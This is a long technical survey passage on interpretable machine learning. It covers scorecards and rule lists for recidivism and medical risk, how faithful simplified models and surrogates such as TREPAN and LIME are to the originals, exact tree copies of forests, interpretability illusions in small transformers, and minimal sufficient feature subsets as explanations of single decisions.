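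A dropped feature may also have been useful for something other than prediction. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argue that probation officers need to know about factors that can change, such as addiction or unemployment, to reduce the risk of reoffending. A model that uses only age and past convictions doesn't give them that information, however accurate it is.

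### Fitting a small model directly

A short formula has a practical advantage over COMPAS because people can check it. If clerks record 1% of answers wrongly, about a quarter of defendants will have at least one error among 28 inputs, compared with only 2% among two inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score because the formula was secret.

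Scorecards avoid this problem. A scorecard is a linear model with a few whole-number weights that anyone can add up on paper. Scorecards are much older than machine learning, and *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces them to a 1928 parole study. Experts used to choose the weights themselves, or fit a regression and round its coefficients.

Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers works badly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lasso model with weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature no longer counts more than the next two, and the last three drop out of the model. An older program, RiskSLIM, instead searches for the best whole-number weights, with a penalty for each feature used. Like the exact solvers described earlier, it rules out whole groups of candidates at once, but its running time still grows very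 quickly. Given 15 minutes, it could not finish a model with more than two features on COMPAS data.

FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, doesn't guarantee the best answer but takes only minutes. It adds one feature at a time, as forward selection does, but keeps the ten best sets at each size instead of one. It then swaps single features to find alternatives that are nearly as good. Finally, it multiplies the weights by various constants before rounding. Multiplying the weights above by 3, for example, and rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves much more of the original model. (The program's own rounding is cleverer, because it considers the weights together.)

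This is one of its scorecards, for patients who have had a biopsy of a breast lesion:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

| Score | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

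A 67-year-old woman whose oval lesion has a circumscribed margin scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which gives her a risk of 13.8%. If the margin were spiculated, she would score −2 + 2 + 3 = 3 and her risk would be 57.6%. She can see how much the margin contributes, and a doctor who thinks it was misread can recalculate the score in seconds.

The scorecard has an AUC of 0.853 on new patients. FasterRisk produced a second scorecard from the same data, with an AUC of 0.859, which ignores oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. The same patient scores −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 on the second scorecard, for a risk of 21.9%. Both scorecards are easy to read and about equally accurate, but they give noticeably different risk estimates for her.

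On six datasets, FasterRisk had a higher AUC than every other scorecard method Liu and colleagues tried. None of those methods was an unrestricted model, so the result doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a scorecard.

Another option is a list of if-then rules. The program CORELS finds the best possible list for a training set and can prove that no better list of the same kind exists. Rudin and colleagues quote in full one of its models for predicting arrest. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts "no arrest" for everyone else. They don't recommend using the model, and it's easy to see why, since a defendant with three prior offences goes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on turning 23. Such an abrupt change would be much harder to find in a secret formula.

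Decision trees can also benefit from an exact search. The usual algorithm picks whichever question looks best at each step, which is how it came to build the wrong tree in Kohavi and John's example. Newer programs compare whole trees instead. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, present one called GRAVITree, for cases where it's urgent to find the people at highest risk, such as intensive-care patients who may die. It minimises

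share of cases misclassified + μ × number of splits where both branches split again

A larger μ makes the tree more like a simple list of questions. The program also requires risk to decrease down the tree, so the patients at highest risk are identified after the fewest questions. In tests on a clinical dataset and many public ones, these trees matched or beat other interpretable models and usually needed fewer questions to identify high-risk cases. However, as with FasterRisk, the main comparison is with other small models.

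### Why noisy outcomes favour small models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that recidivism is one of many problems where simple, accurate models are likely to exist, because the outcomes are partly random. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they find a job, which no questionnaire can predict.

Label noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and random noise then flips 20% of the labels. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

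More variable errors make the training data a worse guide to new cases. For models close to the best in a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(R/δ) + √[(2σ²/n) log(R/δ)]

Here n is the number of training cases, R is the number of models that are close to the best, and σ² is the largest variance among them. In the example, the second term grows by almost half.

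When the analyst sees that the model is less accurate on held-out data than on training data, they switch to a simpler kind of model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and choosing the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation. The best trees were shallower when the data had more noise.

In a simpler class of models, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one. This held on 19 datasets and has been proved for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. Having many good models to choose from makes it more likely that at least one of them is even simpler.

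"Good" in this last step means close to the best model in the simpler class. The analyst still needs the check in the third step to show that any of these models match the complex one. The basic theorem assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, but Semenova and colleagues extend it to noise that varies between cases. Both terms of the bound have n in the denominator. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the second term, so someone with a huge dataset has less reason to simplify even if the outcomes are just as noisy.

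*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds the condition that the simpler models must approximate the complex ones well. Noise alone does not ensure that a simpler model will be as accurate. If chance flips 20% of the labels in the XOR puzzle, a model with both x₁ and x₂ is right 80% of the time, but a model with only one of them is still right only half the time.

### Where small models lose

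On tabular data, where each feature is something like an age or a count, a readable model often seems to lose little accuracy. The loss was only 0.017 of AUC in the 2026 comparison described earlier, though that readable model was not especially sparse. Rudin and colleagues say that even the most powerful methods predict recidivism no better than very simple rules. Several of the studies they cite are their own, and Rudin also helped to create FasterRisk and GRAVITree. Bansak, who has no such connection, found that a complex model combining many decision trees gave somewhat more reliable probabilities than logistic regression did with the same seven features.

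The picture changes when a large number of features each contribute a little. Imagine yes-or-no features that are each right about the label 55% of the time, with independent errors. The best classifier takes a majority vote:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

No selection method can find a good set of 11 features, because all sets of 11 are equally weak. Someone who had measured only 11 would also think that the outcome was very noisy and that no model could do better than a simple one. An outcome that looks random with two features may be quite predictable with a thousand, because noise in this sense depends on what has been measured.

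Text is closer to this example than criminal records are. The sample email in Ng's exercise contains only 45 of the 1,899 vocabulary words, and many emails would contain none of the words in a filter that used only ten. Those emails would all get the same score, b. In photographs and sound recordings, a single pixel or air-pressure reading means almost nothing, and the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. Hooker and colleagues' retrained network classified most photographs correctly with 90% of the pixels removed, but each photograph still had thousands of pixels left, which nobody could read as a list of reasons.

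## Does a simplified model still behave like the original?

A small model can match a large one's accuracy while making quite different decisions, just as the lay majority and COMPAS disagreed on almost a third of defendants. The cleanest way to find out what a simplification changes is to simplify one trained model a step at a time and compare each version with the original. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, did this with classifiers for loan default and fraud.

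### From an equation to a tally

They started from a type of model they had introduced in *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), in which one equation both makes the predictions and serves as the explanation. Its simplest form multiplies the features together, each raised to some power:

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × xₘ^βₘ

Training finds the constant α and the exponents β. The features have to be positive, so the program first rescales each one to run from 0.01 to 10.01. The program then converts z into a probability, as logistic regression does with its score. A product of positive numbers is positive, so z has the same sign as α, and the probability stays on one side of 50% for every case. The equation therefore ranks cases by risk, and the engineer has to choose a cutoff separately.

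The exponents are easy to read. In the equation for loan default, total interest received has an exponent of 1.19, so doubling its rescaled value multiplies z by 2.28. The last payment has an exponent of −0.85, so doubling it nearly halves z. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a weighted sum, much like the spam filter's:

log |z| = log |α| + β₁ log x₁ + … + βₘ log xₘ

Every part of this model is visible, but the loan equation has 42 features. A lasso-style penalty on the exponents during training shrinks the small ones but doesn't reliably make them zero.

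Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate their simplifications with a made-up model of credit-card default with three features left after pruning. Utilization is the share of the credit limit the customer is using. The constant in front is positive, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

| Version | The credit-card model in this form | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned equation | utilization^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4 | exact values, exact exponents |
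| Directional rule | utilization ÷ (months employed × age) | exact values, direction of each effect |
| Scorecard | 5 points for high utilization, 3 for short employment, 1 for low age; flag at 6 | yes-or-no conditions, rough strength of each effect |
| Tally | 1 point for each of the same conditions; flag at 2 | yes-or-no conditions, direction of each effect |

"High" and "low" mean above and below the median in the training data. The strongest feature gets 5 points. The others get points in proportion to their exponents, rounded, with a minimum of 1. For example, months employed gets 5 × 0.9/1.4 = 3.2, which rounds to 3.

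An applicant with high utilization and short employment who isn't young scores 8 on the scorecard and 2 on the tally, so both flag the applicant. A young applicant with short employment but low utilization scores 4 and 2, so only the tally does. With these thresholds, the two disagree on only this one of the eight possible combinations. Both also discard much of the information the equation uses. If an applicant's utilization is above the median and doubles, z rises by a factor of 2.6 while the points stay the same.

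The first step, pruning, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If S is the set of removed features, then for every possible case

|log z(full) − log z(pruned)| ≤ L × (sum of |βⱼ| over the features in S)

where L is the largest size that the logarithm of a rescaled feature can have, here |log 0.01| ≈ 4.6. The proof is short. Each removed term is βⱼ log xⱼ, which can't be larger than L|βⱼ|, and the total can't be larger than the sum of these limits. So removing the smallest exponents first gives the best guarantee for any given number of features.

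It isn't a strong guarantee, though. Dropping age from the credit-card model could change z by a factor of up to 6.3, even though age has the smallest exponent. The bound also assumes the worst value of every feature, but removing a feature that hardly varies between applicants has little effect on the ranking, however large its exponent. Lumadjeng and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the smallest number of features that kept accuracy within 0.01 of the full equation's.

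### What each step costs

Defaults and frauds are rare, so Lumadjeng and colleagues measured accuracy by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real defaults or frauds, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of defaults or frauds in the data. They measured fidelity by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of cases that two versions of a model rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, corrected for ties. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order.

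The table gives accuracy, averaged over five random splits of the data, with τ in brackets.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.846) | 0.642 (0.568) | 0.329 (0.206) | 0.300 (0.196) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.845) | 0.639 (0.831) | 0.333 (0.670) | 0.291 (0.656) |
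| Credit-card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.820) | 0.381 (0.744) | 0.303 (0.375) | 0.334 (0.530) |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.698) | 0.621 (0.614) | 0.018 (0.259) | 0.017 (0.406) |

Pruning barely reduced accuracy. The loan equation went from 42 features to six or seven and lost 0.001 in accuracy, and the card-fraud equation kept only about three of its 30 features. But pruning did change the rankings, and on card fraud about 15% of pairs swapped places (τ = 0.698).

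Both can be true because PR-AUC depends only on how the positive cases rank among the negative ones. Swapping two honest transactions in the ranking leaves it unchanged, and 99.7% of pairs in the card-fraud data are of this kind. Their order may still matter to customers, because it determines whose transactions are wrongly flagged first.

The same pattern is clearer in the credit-card default data. The directional rule was as accurate as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), yet it reversed the equation's ranking of about 13% of pairs. A bank could switch to the rule without losing accuracy, but it couldn't use it to tell a customer how risky the old equation had rated them.

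On loans, the same simplification was costly. In one run, the exponents ranged in size from 1.92 for total interest received to 0.12 for outstanding principal, and the directional rule treats the two as equally important. Lumadjeng and colleagues show how to predict this damage before building the rule. If β is the list of exponents, d the list of their signs (with 0 for dropped features) and Σ the covariance matrix of the logged features, the correlation between the two log-scores is

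ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ × dᵀΣd)

and, for bell-shaped data, τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. In the credit-card example, if the three logged features vary independently and by the same amount,

ρ = (1.4 + 0.9 + 0.4) / √(3 × (1.4² + 0.9² + 0.4²)) = 0.91

which gives a τ of 0.73, so the rule would keep about 86% of pairs in order. On three of the datasets, such predictions were off by only 0.017 on average. On account fraud they were off by 0.236, because the main features there are small counts and many cases tie.

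Scorecards and tallies did badly in almost every test. Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that the card-fraud features are anonymised principal components, which don't suit yes-or-no conditions. The median cutoff alone is probably enough to explain the card-fraud result. If three conditions each hold for half of all transactions, independently, then an eighth of transactions meet all three, but only 0.17% of transactions are frauds. Even if every fraud were in that eighth, just 1.4% of the flagged transactions would be fraudulent. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cutoffs at the median to isolate the effect of using yes-or-no conditions, so these results are not evidence against scorecards like FasterRisk's, whose points come from a search for the best fit to the data.

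The simplified versions can also misrepresent how much each feature mattered. In one account-fraud equation, the number of accounts sharing an internet address had an exponent of 0.56, and the customer's sex had an exponent of 0.01. The scorecard gives them 5 points and 1 point, because every feature on the card gets at least 1 point. The tally requires all four of its conditions, including the customer's sex, so it can never flag customers of the other sex.

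Cutting the loan model from 42 features to seven made a limitation much easier to spot, though perhaps this wasn't the benefit its makers intended. Six of the seven features, such as total interest received and the size of the last payment, record what happened after the lender paid out the money. Only income is available when someone applies. The model may be useful for monitoring existing loans, but it can't help to decide on an application.

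Lumadjeng and colleagues checked whether the short feature lists were an artifact of pruning after training by using iterative hard thresholding during training instead. This method chose the same features on three datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth, and its equations were 0.004 to 0.016 more accurate. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods judge features by the size of their exponents in the same kind of equation.

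Finally, they showed four versions of the loan and account-fraud models to 36 people, without any accuracy figures, and analysed the answers of the 34 who worked in finance or risk (14) or in AI research (20). For every version, including the pruned equation, at least 92% of answers about how a feature affected the prediction were correct. Respondents rated the three simpler forms as easier to understand than the equation. When asked which they would use in practice, the finance group chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a scorecard or tally 29% of the time. The AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally 72% of the time, although these had lost about half or more of the accuracy on both models, and they could not have seen that loss by looking at a scorecard. The sample is too small to show much about the two professions.

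### Imitating a different kind of model

A pruned equation is still an equation. A neural network usually has no readable version of the same kind, so engineers fit a surrogate from another class of models, such as short decision trees. Vidal and Ferry write the general aim as choosing the model g that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the original model, L measures how much g disagrees with h, R measures the size of g, and λ sets how much weight size gets. Suppose L is the share of cases on which g and h disagree, R is the number of leaves (end points) of a tree, and λ is 0.01. An extra leaf is then worth adding only if it reduces disagreement by more than one percentage point.

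Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe an early method called TREPAN. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, where few training cases reach each branch. TREPAN can invent as many cases as it likes, because the network will supply a label for any of them. It draws the invented values from each feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the answers already given higher up the tree, and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It always extends the branch with the highest value of

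share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

and stops at 15 questions at most, to keep the tree readable. (A question can be of the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so 15 questions can involve more than 15 conditions.)

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
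| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The trees were more accurate than ordinary trees trained on the true labels, so they had learned something useful from the networks. The last column can be calculated from the other three because each task has two categories. On protein-coding DNA, the tree has a fidelity of 92.4% but reproduces only a little over half of the network's mistakes, so it is little help to someone trying to understand why the network got a particular case wrong.

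### When an exact copy exists

Some models can be simplified without changing their output at all. An ensemble of decision trees, such as a random forest, classifies each case by a vote of its trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a program that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble on every possible input, not just on the cases in a dataset.

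The method works because each question in the ensemble compares one feature with a cutoff. The cutoffs divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble's vote is the same everywhere inside a box. If all the boxes in a region have the same outcome, the region becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the program finds the cutoff that divides the region into two parts whose trees are as shallow as possible, then repeats the process on each part. It stores every result so that it never solves the same region twice. Finding the shallowest matching tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches an ensemble, but the program solved the problem for forests of ten small trees on six datasets with up to 17 features.

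The exact copies could be very large. On average, a forest had 51 leaves in total, while the equivalent tree had 567 when the program minimised depth and 227 when it minimised leaves. Sizes varied widely between datasets. The smallest exact tree had 37 leaves on the COMPAS data, where the forest had 47, but 890 on a breast-cancer dataset, where the forest had 61.

A simple vote shows where the extra leaves come from. If 11 trees each ask one yes-or-no question about a different feature and the majority decides, the ensemble has 22 leaves. A single tree that reproduces the vote exactly needs 924, because it has to track the count along every possible sequence of answers and can stop only when one side has six votes. This tree removes the voting that made the ensemble hard to follow, but it is also hard to follow because it spells out every way the vote could go.

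Many of the leaves in an exact tree are for cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every question that had the same answer for all the training cases. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, and the smaller trees had an average accuracy of 80.3%, compared with the forest's 80.4%. However, they were no longer exact copies of the forest. On a diabetes dataset, the smaller tree was slightly more accurate than the forest, which would be impossible if the two always agreed.

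Vidal and Ferry describe methods from 2026 for pruning an ensemble. These methods guarantee identical predictions, but only for inputs that resemble the data, or only where the original ensemble is also confident. How useful this guarantee is depends on whether future cases will resemble past ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how simplified neural networks behave when the inputs change. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([])[]. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back.

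To predict a closing bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second layer computes a list of numbers for the current position and one for each earlier position, then gives the most weight to the earlier positions whose lists best match the current one. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to a few dimensions using a method closely related to principal component analysis. They then ran the network with the reduced lists and compared its predictions with the original's.

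A reduced version with as few as four dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the reduced version often gave a different answer. On strings nested more than ten levels deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a reduced version with eight dimensions got some cases at levels 11 and 12 wrong that the original got right. Anyone who studied only the reduced version would have underestimated the original's accuracy on unfamiliar patterns and deeply nested strings.

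Another simplification would lead to the opposite mistake, making the original network look more reliable than it is. The original's second layer normally puts most of its weight on one position and spreads the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues put all the weight on the best match, which hardly changed the predictions for familiar or unfamiliar patterns. On deeper nesting, though, the simplified network did slightly better than the original.

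They attribute the first failure to the strongest dimensions carrying coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That is enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer detail, which the simplification removes because it varies less in the data.

The same problem appeared, though less consistently, in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. When the networks were trained on Java, the reduced versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, which involved words that had appeared earlier in the code, a network with one reduced component agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference to how well they matched.

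The dimensions in these experiments are constructed features, but removing original features carries the same risk. Suppose a spam filter's weight for "invoice" matters only for one type of scam, and the test emails contain no such scams. A surrogate without that word would have perfect fidelity in the test but fail on that type of scam.

### Fidelity near a single case

Many surrogates are meant to be right only in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the classification of an email, it deletes random groups of words, records the original model's output for each altered email, and fits a short linear model to the results. Altered emails that are closer to the original count for more. The objective is a local version of the one above:

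L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, g is the surrogate and π measures closeness to the email. For text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can be faithful near one case and wrong elsewhere.

A surrogate can also match the original model well across the neighbourhood but poorly at its centre. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points where its probability was close to 50%. For each point, he fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on 3,000 random variations and compared the two models on 4,500 new ones. The average squared difference between their probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point, a typical difference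 of about 33 percentage points. Only 4.3% of the variations were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. The points were deliberately difficult, but a rejected applicant who just missed the cutoff is also close to the model's dividing line.

Surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can also rank different features first. Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data, using several ways of generating the variations. Shuffling features among similar people changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, while the average squared disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Even drawing a second sample the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Someone who wants to hide a model's use of a feature can therefore compare several surrogates with similar fidelity and pick one that leaves the feature out.

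### The same answers for different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, directly tested whether models that give the same answers also do so for the same reasons. Their surrogates were other language models rather than simplified ones, because they wanted to know whether researchers can learn about a closed commercial model by studying an open one. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The models, such as GPT-4o, were fairly old, partly because newer ones like the GPT-5 family don't provide the probabilities that the test requires. For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence of the passage at a time and recorded how much the model's preference changed.

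They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median across all pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation in the measurements explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs agreed with each other at 0.913 or higher.

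However, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises partly because the models often gave the correct answer, which pushes their numbers in the same direction. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions. When the correct answer was "no", they were 0.407 and 0.429. So models do not always agree more on answers than on reasons. But agreement between two models' answers still leaves most of the variation in their reasons unexplained.

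Agreement also depended on the question. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence of the passage had influenced GPT-4o most. The guess was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. On that same third, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time.

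## Which features are enough to explain a single decision?

Explaining a single decision doesn't require a surrogate, because one can test the original model directly. Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan. It is useful to know which of the applicant's details were enough to guarantee approval, whatever the other details on the form had been.

To make this exact, let f be the classifier, x the case and S a set of features. S is a sufficient subset if

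f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on the features in S

The full set of features always passes this test, so it is useless as an explanation. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. Every smallest subset is minimal, but a minimal subset may have more features than the smallest one.

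Suppose the bank approves a loan if

(income AND credit history) OR guarantor

and the applicant has all three. Greedy deletion finds a minimal subset by trying to free the features one at a time. If the features that are still fixed guarantee approval, the freed feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The result depends on the order:

| Step | Guarantor first | Income first |
|---|---|---|
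| 1 | Free the guarantor. Income and history still guarantee approval, so drop it. | Free income. The guarantor still guarantees approval, so drop it. |
| 2 | Free income. History alone guarantees nothing, so keep income. | Free history. The guarantor still guarantees approval, so drop it. |
| 3 | Free history. Income alone guarantees nothing, so keep history. | Free the guarantor. Nothing is fixed any more, so keep it. |
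| Result | {income, history} | {guarantor} |

Both results are minimal, but only {guarantor} is the smallest. One pass is enough because a feature that was needed when more features were fixed is still needed when fewer are fixed.

No single feature is necessary here, since the applicant would still be approved after losing any one of the three. *ExplAIner* (2026), however, gives an example with four features where the minimal subsets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, so every explanation includes feature 1. In the loan case, if the bank reports only "you had a guarantor", that is true, but it doesn't tell the applicant that they would have been approved without one.

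A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have to change. A contrastive explanation gives a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes how these explanations relate to minimal sufficient subsets. For the approved applicant, the contrastive explanations are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, history}. Each shares a feature with every minimal sufficient subset, because the approval would stand if any sufficient subset stayed unchanged. Anyone who has all the contrastive explanations can therefore work out all the minimal sufficient subsets, and vice versa.

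The same work also summarises the minimal subsets by giving each feature a score, the share of all minimal subsets that contain it. In the loan example, all three features score one half, even though the guarantor is enough alone and income isn't. The score is simple to read, but it doesn't show which combinations of features are enough to explain the decision.

### Guarantees, probabilities and masks

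Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called minimal sufficient subsets "prime-implicant explanations", after a term from logic. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists two other names for them, "sufficient reasons" and "abductive explanations". Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that finding these subsets is a special case of abduction.

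Shih and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier for university admissions. It has four yes-or-no features: work experience, good grades, a passed entrance exam, and being a first-time applicant. It admits anyone whose calculated probability is at least 50%. An applicant with all four has a probability of 99.7% and three minimal sufficient subsets:

| Subset | Lowest probability for anyone with these features |
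|---|---|
| Experience, grades | 91% |
| Grades, exam, first-time applicant | 61% |
| Experience, exam, first-time applicant | 56% |

All three guarantee admission, but the last does so only narrowly. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that such a guarantee covers the predicted class, not the model's confidence in it.

To find the subsets, Shih and colleagues convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart of questions about the features that gives the same decision as the classifier for every possible input. They applied this to a classifier that predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. One Republican's classification had 30 minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest with nine votes. Across all the classifier's decisions there were 506 such subsets, and none had fewer than nine votes, so no decision could be justified with only a few.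 The diagram can also grow exponentially with the number of features. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends this approach to classifiers with more than two categories.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a decision with an anchor, a set of feature conditions that is very likely, but not guaranteed, to be enough to produce it. If those conditions hold and the other features are filled in at random, the classification stays the same in at least, say, 95% of cases. The program estimates this percentage by sampling, so it needs only the model's outputs.

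Whether a set of features is an anchor depends on the bank's applicants as well as its rule, because the applicants determine how the program fills in the other features. Suppose 90% of applicants have a good credit history and half have a guarantor, independently. Someone with an income is then rejected only 10% × 50% = 5% of the time, so {income} is an anchor at the 95% level, even though income alone doesn't guarantee approval. At another bank with the same rule, where half have a good history and 10% have a guarantor, {income} preserves the approval only 55% of the time.

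The Alan Turing Institute lists some practical drawbacks of Anchors. Continuous features such as income have to be cut into ranges, sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and there may be no rule that is precise enough.

An outsider may have no better option, though. Xing and Lagniez (2026) point out in *MiSS* that querying a model can't establish a full guarantee when the free features are continuous, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. They also use a probability threshold, for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes. Probabilities also complicate the search for a minimal set, because fixing one more feature can make a set less reliable. For example, a scam email might contain a word typical of honest mail, and fixing that word lowers the chance that the filter still labels the email as spam. Removing features one at a time therefore doesn't prove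 that a set is minimal.

A third option is to replace all the other features with a fixed stand-in for "missing". Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call the resulting sets sufficient input subsets. Their procedure masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose masking lowers the model's output least, until all are masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen threshold, and the restored features form the first subset. The procedure repeats on the remaining features and stops when they can no longer bring the output to the threshold, according to the criteria in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022).

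With "no" as the mask, the procedure finds both {guarantor} and {income, history} in the loan example. But the subsets it finds can't share features. In the admissions example, it finds {experience, grades} and then stops because the exam and first-time status aren't enough to explain the decision, so it misses the other two explanations.

The methods differ mainly in what they let the other features do:

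| Method | Other features | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prime-implicant or abductive explanation | Take every possible value | The class never changes |
| Anchor | Drawn at random | The class stays the same with high probability |
| Sufficient input subset | Replaced by a fixed mask | The model's output reaches the threshold for one masked input |

Suppose a spam filter masks a word by treating it as absent. The words "our" and "click" might then be a sufficient input subset, because the filter classifies an email with only those two words as spam. It could still let through a long work email that contains both.

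### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

A linear model is the easy case. Let dⱼ be the most that changing feature j could lower the score of an email that the filter classed as spam. A set S is sufficient exactly when

sum of dⱼ over the features outside S < score

If the score is 0.65 and five features have d = 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, fixing the first two is sufficient, because the other three can lower the score by at most 0.6. No single feature is sufficient. Fixing features in descending order of d until the rest can't change the decision gives a smallest subset. Greedy deletion finds the same subset if it tries to free the least important features first. If it starts with the most important, it frees 0.5, keeps 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and frees 0.1, which leaves three fixed features instead of two.

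This formula also shows why exact explanations can be long. The scam letter that Burrell tested scored above zero by less than the contribution of "please" and the money. The words left free must therefore have a combined d below that margin. Words missing from the letter also count, since adding one with a negative weight would lower the score. A minimal sufficient subset for the letter would probably have hundreds of entries, most of them recording the absence of such a word.

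In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared model types by how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient subset of at most k features exists. For linear models with yes-or-no features, the sorting method solves this problem in polynomial time. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, even though people can read such trees. It is easy to check one proposed subset by following both branches wherever the tree tests a feature outside the subset and seeing whether any path reaches a leaf with another class. But the sorting method doesn't work for trees, because a feature's importance depends on which branch the case is in, so the features have no single order of importance.

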